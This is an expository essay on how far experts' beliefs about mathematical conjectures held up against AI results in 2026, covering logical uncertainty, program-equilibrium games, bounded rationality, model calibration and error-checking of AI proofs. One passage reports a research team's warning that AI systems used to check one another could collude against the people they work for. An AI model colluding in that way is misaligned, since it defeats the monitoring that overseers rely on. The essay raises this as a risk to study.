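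The counterexample disproves the conjecture in every dimension above two, because one can add further coordinates and leave them unchanged (*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, constructs other counterexamples in each of these dimensions, some of which send as many points as we like to a typical target. In one dimension the conjecture is true, because a polynomial with a constant, non-zero slope is a straight line. The two-dimensional case was still open in September 2026, when theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, discussed a new proof for some special maps.

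It is hard to say how many experts had believed the conjecture. Van den Essen wrote in 1997 that some people suspected it was false for large numbers of variables. 观察者网's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), a Chinese commentary published days after the announcement, therefore overstates the agreement when it says that successes in special cases had persuaded everyone that the conjecture was true but hard to prove.

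The commentary's more persuasive point is that people had mostly looked for proofs. Suppose a mathematician in 1939 was 80% sure of the conjecture. She thought there was a 50% chance that someone would prove it by 2026 if it was true, but only a 10% chance that someone would find a counterexample by then if it was false, because few people would look for one. Just before the announcement, with the question still open, she should have been 0.40/(0.40 + 0.18), or about 69%, sure. On these figures, decades of failed proofs were a reason for more doubt, even though it was natural to conclude that the conjecture was true and just hard to prove.

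### How often were the conjectures false?

Three of these four famous beliefs turned out to be false, but people remember surprises, so the larger collections are a better guide. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems in the October release (21%). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and about a quarter of the results people had obtained over the previous decade. This is evidence that AI systems don't succeed mainly by finding counterexamples.

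Mathematicians were not necessarily right about the other four fifths. A counterexample contradicts expert opinion only if experts expected the general claim to hold, and sometimes they expected a counterexample or had no opinion. Mathematicians can also refute a conjecture without producing a specific counterexample, as Odlyzko and te Riele did with Mertens's. Some results settle only part of a problem; OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

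The unsolved problems matter even more. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372. If we treat every problem as a plain conjecture, the 78 counterexamples as refutations, and the other 294 results as confirmations, the share of false conjectures among all 4,000 could be as low as 2% or as high as 93%. The low figure assumes that every unsolved conjecture is true, and the high figure that every one is false. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about whether true conjectures are easier to settle than false ones.

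The cases are not independent either. Soon after the unit distance result, four mathematicians used related techniques to refute another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products, for sets of real numbers, though the version for whole numbers remained open. If one unfamiliar technique can overturn several beliefs in the same area, two refutations there are weaker evidence about mathematicians' judgement in general than two from unrelated fields would be.

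### Which conjectures get counted

Lists of open problems leave out the guesses that people settle quickly. A mathematician may make several in an afternoon and refute most of them the same day, and nobody keeps a record. A false conjecture with a small counterexample rarely becomes famous, and a true one with a short proof soon becomes a theorem. The famous open conjectures are the ones that were hard to prove or refute, so the share of them that are true could be quite different from the share among mathematical guesses in general.

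Compilers also choose problems in different ways. djbinder's ranking favours problems that many papers mention. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models compare 1,273 problems in pairs by importance, and states that its ranking is neither an expert consensus nor a forecast. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős's problems in 2023, partly to find obscure ones that modern methods could easily resolve. An early success on his list may therefore show only that the problem had received little attention.

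Some problems labeled "open" have already been solved. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of one problem on Bloom's list, which he and Liam Price had obtained from a language model. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in 1977. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 conjectures marked as open on the list, solved four, and found old solutions to nine others. Anyone using such a list to study beliefs about unsolved problems must first remove the problems that were already solved, because experts who knew the literature could have relied on a proof.

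The wording of a problem may reveal what answer the person who posed it expected, but it can mislead, and opinions may change several times before the problem is solved. Keller only asked whether his maps were always invertible. Van den Essen recalls that people then called this "Keller's problem", and later, more often, the Jacobian conjecture. A historian who relied on the modern name would credit Keller with a false belief that he never stated. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether an equation has whole-number solutions, which suggests that he expected one to exist. Matiyasevich's work in 1970 showed that there is none. The October release includes a proof that no procedure works for solutions in fractions either, though it depends on two other new results from the same release. The 1970 theorem had already made such an answer much less surprising.

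Wording also affects what we count as a counterexample. The claim that n log n steps are necessary covers all multiplication algorithms, so one faster algorithm would refute it. If Schönhage and Strassen had asked for a faster algorithm instead, the same discovery would count as a solution. For a fair count, someone would have to write down the expected answer to each question before looking at the result.

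### Polls, markets and dates

William Gasarch of the University of Maryland polled researchers in 2002, 2012 and 2019 on P versus NP, the question of whether polynomial time is enough to solve every problem whose solutions we can check in polynomial time. We can quickly check a completed sudoku of any size, for example, but nobody knows a method that always completes one quickly. The share of respondents who expected the answer to be no, meaning that P and NP differ, rose from 61% to 83% and then 88%. Among those Gasarch regarded as experts in 2019, it was 99%.

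Agreement may have grown less than these figures suggest. In 2002, 61 of the 100 respondents said P and NP differ, nine said they are equal, and most of the rest had no opinion. Of the 70 who chose either answer, 87% already thought they differ. The respondents were also volunteers, not a random sample.

A poll measures how many mathematicians believe a conjecture, but not how confident each of them is. If 88 out of 100 say that P and NP differ, each of the 88 might be 55% sure or 99.9% sure. This difference matters for judging the results of 2026. If mathematicians had given each general conjecture in the October release a credence of about 80%, and about a fifth had then failed, they would have been well calibrated. If they had been 99% sure of each, the same results would show serious overconfidence. Nobody seems to have collected such credences before the answers came, so the evidence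 fits both accounts.

The best-known advance forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis concerned when someone would settle it, not whether it was true. In May 2026, *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) quoted the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that nothing was happening and that he didn't expect anything to happen. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that Tao suggested 2050 about a month before the proof. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the central estimate was in the 2040s in July and still 2035 a few days before the announcement. When someone asked Claude for a forecast covering a 40-day window, it gave a probability of 0.05%.

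One early proof doesn't refute a forecast spread over many years. If the chance of a solution was the same each year, a forecaster with a median date of 2035 would have given about 7% to the first year, and one with a median of 2050 would have given about 3%. Anyone who makes many forecasts will see events that improbable fairly often. The stronger criticism is that these forecasters did not expect AI to improve so quickly, which could make their dates too late for every open problem. Mowshowitz adds that many people on Metaculus don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the 2035 figure may have been later than the date they would have given in November.

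These mistakes about timing are not evidence that people misjudged the mathematics. A number theorist who was 99% sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and also sure that she would not live to see a proof, would have been wrong only about the timing. In the week after Alpöge's announcement, the price on a prediction market for someone settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction, though he also thinks the old price was too low. The contract pays out whichever way the question is settled, so a computer scientist who was 99% sure that P and NP differ had little reason to change that estimate when the price rose.

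## Logical uncertainty in artificial agents

A computer scientist can hold an opinion on P versus NP for decades without having to act on it, but a program that plays chess against a clock or negotiates with another program has to act before it can finish the relevant calculations. Demski and Garrabrant treat this problem as part of a wider one for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Standard Bayesian reasoning starts with a large collection of complete hypotheses about the world and rules some of them out. An agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot store even one of these hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant list logical uncertainty, which they describe as the problem of combining logic with probability, among the open problems that this creates.

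Emmy's world may contain other programs, whose code she can read but does not have time to run. Her own later decisions also depend on calculations she has not done yet. Because thinking takes time, she has to decide when to stop and act.

### Two programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who cannot see each other's plans will probably each get 1 point instead of 3.

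The players may do better if they are programs that read each other's code before moving. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. No defector can exploit FairBot, as long as PA proves only true statements about what programs do.

The outcome between two FairBots is harder to see, since each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. It follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, which says that if PA proves "if S is provable in PA, then S is true", then PA also proves S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S had a proof, each FairBot would eventually find the proof it needed and cooperate, so S would be true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves S, and both FairBots cooperate.

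FairBot may search forever for a proof, so a practical version needs a limit on its search. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which defects unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate. Andrew Critch and colleagues had shown that two copies cooperate when k is large enough, and Duclaux and colleagues have now formalized the theory in Lean. *Math for AI safety* lists how large k must be as an open problem.

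Suppose DupocBot plays against Copier, a program with far more computing time. Copier first calculates a remote digit of pi. If the digit is a 7, Copier defects. Otherwise, it runs DupocBot's program to find out what DupocBot will do, and makes the same move. DupocBot can read Copier's code, but no proof of k characters settles the digit, so it finds no proof that Copier will cooperate. It defects, Copier defects too, and each gets 1 point. DupocBot would have done the same against a program that always defects, because its search has only two results, "proved" and "not proved".

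An agent with credences can do better. Let q be its credence that the digit is not a 7. If the agent defects, it gets 1 point whatever the digit is. If it cooperates, it gets 3 points when the digit is not a 7 and nothing when it is, so it expects 3q points. It should cooperate if q is above 1/3. At a credence of 90%, it expects 2.7 points from cooperating.

A logical inductor could supply this credence and keep updating it. Suppose the agent meets a long series of Copiers, each with a more remote digit. Its first few credences might be anything. If the digits look random to efficient programs, its credence that the current opponent will return cooperation approaches 90%. Its credence about any particular opponent approaches 0 or 1 after the deductive process settles that opponent's digit. Over ten typical games at 90%, the agent earns about 27 points and DupocBot earns 10. However, about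 one Copier in ten exploits the agent, which never happens to DupocBot.

If an opponent's move does not depend on the agent's, the agent does better by defecting, however confident it is that the opponent will cooperate. If such an opponent cooperates with probability q, the agent expects 3q points from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q from defecting. Cooperating makes sense against Copier only because Copier's move depends on the agent's. The agent therefore has to consider what would follow from a move it will not make, which requires the logical counterfactuals that functional decision theory also needs.

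Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only a probability distribution over the programs their opponent might be. That uncertainty is empirical because seeing the opponent's code would remove it, whereas an agent facing Copier has seen the code and is still unsure. In the team's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, programs that learned more about each other cooperated more. The team sees a danger in this, because developers sometimes rely on one AI system to check another, and the two could cooperate against the people they work for.

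### How long to think

The agent might be able to calculate Copier's digit before it moves. It would then defect if the digit was a 7 and cooperate otherwise, so it would expect 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 points. This is only 0.1 points more than it would expect from acting on a credence of 90%, so the agent should skip the calculation if the computing resources it uses are worth more than that.

An agent with a worse credence, such as 50%, would expect 1.5 points from cooperating immediately and 2 points from calculating first, so it would be willing to give up as much as 0.5 points to calculate, five times as much as it should. An agent therefore needs sensible credences already to decide well how long to think.

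I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality in 1971, according to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Type I, or perfect rationality, ignores the resources that thinking uses, while type II takes them into account. A type II chess program would examine whichever positions lead it to the best move before its time runs out. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their logical induction algorithm does not "think about what to think about", so it does not help a program choose those positions.

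### Predicting one's own decisions

Löb's theorem makes two FairBots cooperate, but it can mislead an agent that reasons about itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

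Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". Suppose S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of S is then true, and the second half is true because the agent does not take the $10. This reasoning can be formalized in Peano arithmetic (PA), so PA proves that S is true if S is provable. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. An agent that searches for long enough will find that proof and take the $5, so more computation does not correct the mistake.

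A similar difficulty arises when an agent has to trust a later version of itself. Suppose both versions use the same axioms, and the agent wants to prove that everything the later version can prove is true. By Löb's theorem, a theory can prove this about all its own proofs only if it proves every statement, including the false ones. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle, and it also applies to trusting a more powerful successor. Logical inductors partly avoid it because they come to trust their later prices with high probability, without proving that those prices are right.

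### A betting criterion for choices

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe a choice that no agent can make optimally while knowing in advance what it will do. The agent can take half a point for certain or accept an offer that pays 1 point if the agent's program takes the half point on this problem, and nothing otherwise. The agent would prefer the offer if it knew that it would take the half point, and would prefer the half point if it knew that it would accept the offer.

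Their theory concerns an agent that faces a long series of choices. In each round, it picks an option and estimates its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Programs called hypotheses play a role like that of traders in logical induction. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is boundedly rational if it meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it gets.
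2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendation in some rounds. The agent may continue to reject the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in each round an agent chooses between a guaranteed amount x, which varies from round to round, and the value of a remote binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49 points. If the digits look random, 1,000 tests earn about 500 points, more than the 490 it promised. The agent cannot keep rejecting this hypothesis, so its estimates must eventually stay at 0.49 or more. The same is true for every other promise below 1/2. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for the digit falls about 400 points short over 1,000 tests, so the agent may ignore its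 advice.

Another hypothesis recommends the certain amount x and promises x, which that choice always yields. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of x and 1/2. By the first condition, the agent must also earn that much on average. If it cannot predict the digits, it can do this only by choosing the digit when x is below 1/2 and the certain amount when x is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

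Oesterheld and colleagues prove that computationally bounded agents can meet these conditions. If such an agent always has an option worth at least some fixed amount, it learns to earn at least that much on average. It therefore avoids Dutch books in the long run. It also learns to earn at least the average payout of an option that pays randomly, or in a way that looks random to efficient programs, if that average is fixed. When two such agents play a game against each other repeatedly, they can settle on any pattern of play that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these patterns include both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so the theory does not predict which will happen.

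As with logical induction, the guarantees hold only in the long run. The agent need not value its first bet on a digit of pi at 1/2, and Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could determine the right odds for a single bet on Goldbach's conjecture.

Choices are also harder to evaluate than credences. The deductive process eventually reveals whether a digit was a 7, whatever probability a logical inductor gave it. But an agent that makes choices sees only the reward for the option it took, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave the rewards for the other options undefined. This works well for the choice between the half point and the offer. The agent gets nothing every time it tests the offer, so any hypothesis that predicts a full point for accepting it fails. The agent learns to take the half point without working out what reward the offer would have given.

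In other cases, the tests may be misleading. If the agent tested the digit only in rounds when it was 0, it would reject good advice, so the argument about pi has to assume that the choice of test rounds is unrelated to the digits. Tests can also lose points. When x is 0.6, choosing the digit loses 0.1 points on average, but the agent can test less and less often so that its average loss over all rounds approaches zero. Testing less often does not help with an option that is available only once or that would destroy the agent. I think this is the theory's most serious limitation for real machines, because those are often the most important decisions.

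### What a language model's confidence means

We can also get credences about mathematics from a language model, either by prompting it for the probability that its answer is correct or by asking the same question many times and counting how often it gives that answer. If 14 of 20 attempts give the same answer, the sampled confidence in it is 70%. The two measures can differ. Sampling measures consistency, so Sam's damaged calculator, which answers "prime" for every number, would have a sampled confidence of 100% even when it is wrong.

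Training can encourage or discourage calibration, depending on what it rewards. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". It then scores better on average by guessing than by answering "I don't know", even if the guess has only a 5% chance of being right. Suppose instead that the model must state a credence c with its answer, and loses (1 − c)² points if the answer is right and c² points if it is wrong. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model that states 70% loses 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 points on average. It would lose 0.30 by stating 100% and 0.25 by stating 50%. The average loss is lowest when the model states the true probability. This rule therefore rewards calibration on the training problems, but the model's credences could still be poor on research problems of a different kind.

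No deployed model is known to satisfy the logical induction criterion. A model with fixed weights that answers each question by a fixed procedure cannot satisfy it. Its credences never change, so they already equal their limit. But a logical inductor's credences in the limit are coherent and give PA probability 1, and no program can compute such credences. A model that kept learning, or thought for longer each day, would escape this argument. Even then, no test of its answers could show whether it met the criterion, which allows any finite number of mistakes and can be violated despite any finite number of correct answers.

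### Can models tell good proofs from bad ones?

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research as a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at all ten and warns that it was hard to establish whether they were correct without expert review. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that experts judged about five of the ten correct. Most of the assessors accepted six solutions from Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia.

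Models can also look for mistakes in proofs. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), human experts reviewed 29 objections that an AI judge had raised to AI-written proofs, and confirmed 26 of them (about 90%). In the other three, the judge had wrongly claimed that a proof left out a case. When the researchers gave the model a summary of each confirmed error, it produced an acceptable new proof every time. The 90% figure does not show how many errors the judge missed. We need both rates to assess its reliability, as with the method that affirmed 95% of truths and 40% of falsehoods.

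In one of Liu's examples, three leading AI systems reviewed a number theory manuscript over twelve rounds and found no errors. OSVerify, a tool that Liu helped to develop, then found one, using one agent to propose errors and another to check whether they were real. If each round had independently had a 50% chance of finding the error, the probability that all twelve would miss it would have been 1 in 4,096. More likely, the systems tended to miss the same kinds of error. Repeating the Miller–Rabin test works because each round uses a new random base, but asking similar models to reread the same proof gives no such guarantee.

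These error rates don't measure calibration. For that, we would also have to know how confident the model was in each proof before the experts reviewed it. The error rates also don't show how well a model can judge statements it cannot prove. We could test that by asking a model for its credence in each of a few thousand open conjectures before it tried to settle them, then scoring those credences as answers came in. The conjectures that remained unsettled could make the results misleading, as they do for human mathematicians.

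### Mistakes in 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October release is a larger test of AI-written mathematics. According to Liu, OpenAI had verified only about half of the manuscripts at the time. The company warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues". This warning is fair, but readers cannot tell from it how likely any particular paper is to be wrong.

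The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts within days. Liu also reports that OSVerify checked eleven of the OpenAI preprints and in each one found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed.

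Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, about 0.4%, but this is not an estimate of the error rate. Nobody could have read most of the papers in a day, and a single mistake caused all three withdrawals. Some papers were also hard to assess. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column, the Princeton mathematician Mihalis Dafermos said that several papers on black holes were too vague for him to point to a specific flaw. A paper like that could stay on the list without anyone having found a mistake or a proof in it.

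By 9 October, about 42% of the papers had proofs in Lean. A computer has checked every step of these proofs, so the remaining question is whether each formal statement matches the paper's claim. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, told Quanta Magazine that some of the formal proofs appeared to establish weaker statements than the papers claimed, though he had not confirmed this himself.

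People make this kind of mistake too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team translated 50 published theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the results. AI systems then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In another seven cases, they found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually trivial, without which the theorem was false. AI made the mathematics more reliable in this case because the team could check each objection and correct the statement.

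*K2-Horizon* (2026) points out that most AI-written mathematics does not come with a formal proof or a construction that a program can test. Confidence in such work has to depend on the model's record, how carefully people have reviewed the argument, and whether the result fits what mathematicians already know.

### A limit on systems that never make mistakes

Even a perfect record would leave some problems unsolved, according to Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They consider systems that may answer a question or abstain, and define three properties:

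- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct.
- People trust it if they assume that it is accurate.
- It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three. In the simplest version, A is a system that always finishes and decides whether other programs eventually stop. We write a program G that runs A to check whether G itself stops. If A outputs yes, G runs forever. If A outputs anything else or abstains, G stops immediately.

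If A answered that G stops, G would run forever, and if A answered that G runs forever, G would stop. An accurate A must therefore abstain, in which case G stops. People who assume that A is accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that G stops, so they can solve a problem that A cannot. The full proof also covers systems that make random choices or may never finish.

The people in this argument know that A is accurate, but A cannot safely assume this about itself. They have proved only that G stops if A is accurate, and A might be able to prove the same conditional. Suppose A reasons from a list of axioms, and we add the assumption that everything A can prove, including with this new assumption, is true. By Löb's theorem, A could then prove every statement, so it would no longer be accurate. We could instead add the weaker assumption that everything the old version of A could prove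 is true. If the old version was accurate, the new one can safely conclude that G stops, but we can write another program that defeats the new version in the same way.

The assumption of trust is also stronger than it seems. Panigrahy and Sharan allow people to base this trust on testing or experience. But if people are only 99% sure that A is accurate, the argument supports a credence of at least 99% that G stops, which is less certainty than most people expect from a provably correct solution. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar limit for calibrated systems, which state probabilities instead of abstaining.

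The argument applies to people too, so it does not show that they can reason in ways that machines cannot. We could write a program that asks Emmy's designer whether the program will stop, and runs forever if she says yes. If she never makes mistakes, she cannot say yes, but colleagues who trust her can conclude that it will stop. Another AI system that trusts A could likewise conclude that G stops. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the arguments of Roger Penrose and John Lucas, who used Gödel's theorem to claim that human insight exceeds what any machine can do.

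The definition of human-level reasoning is also strict. A system that solved every problem mathematicians care about, and abstained only on programs that refer to its own answers, would not meet it. The accuracy condition allows no mistakes. The model that wrote the October manuscripts violated it with a misplaced minus sign, so this theorem places no limit on which problems that model can solve.
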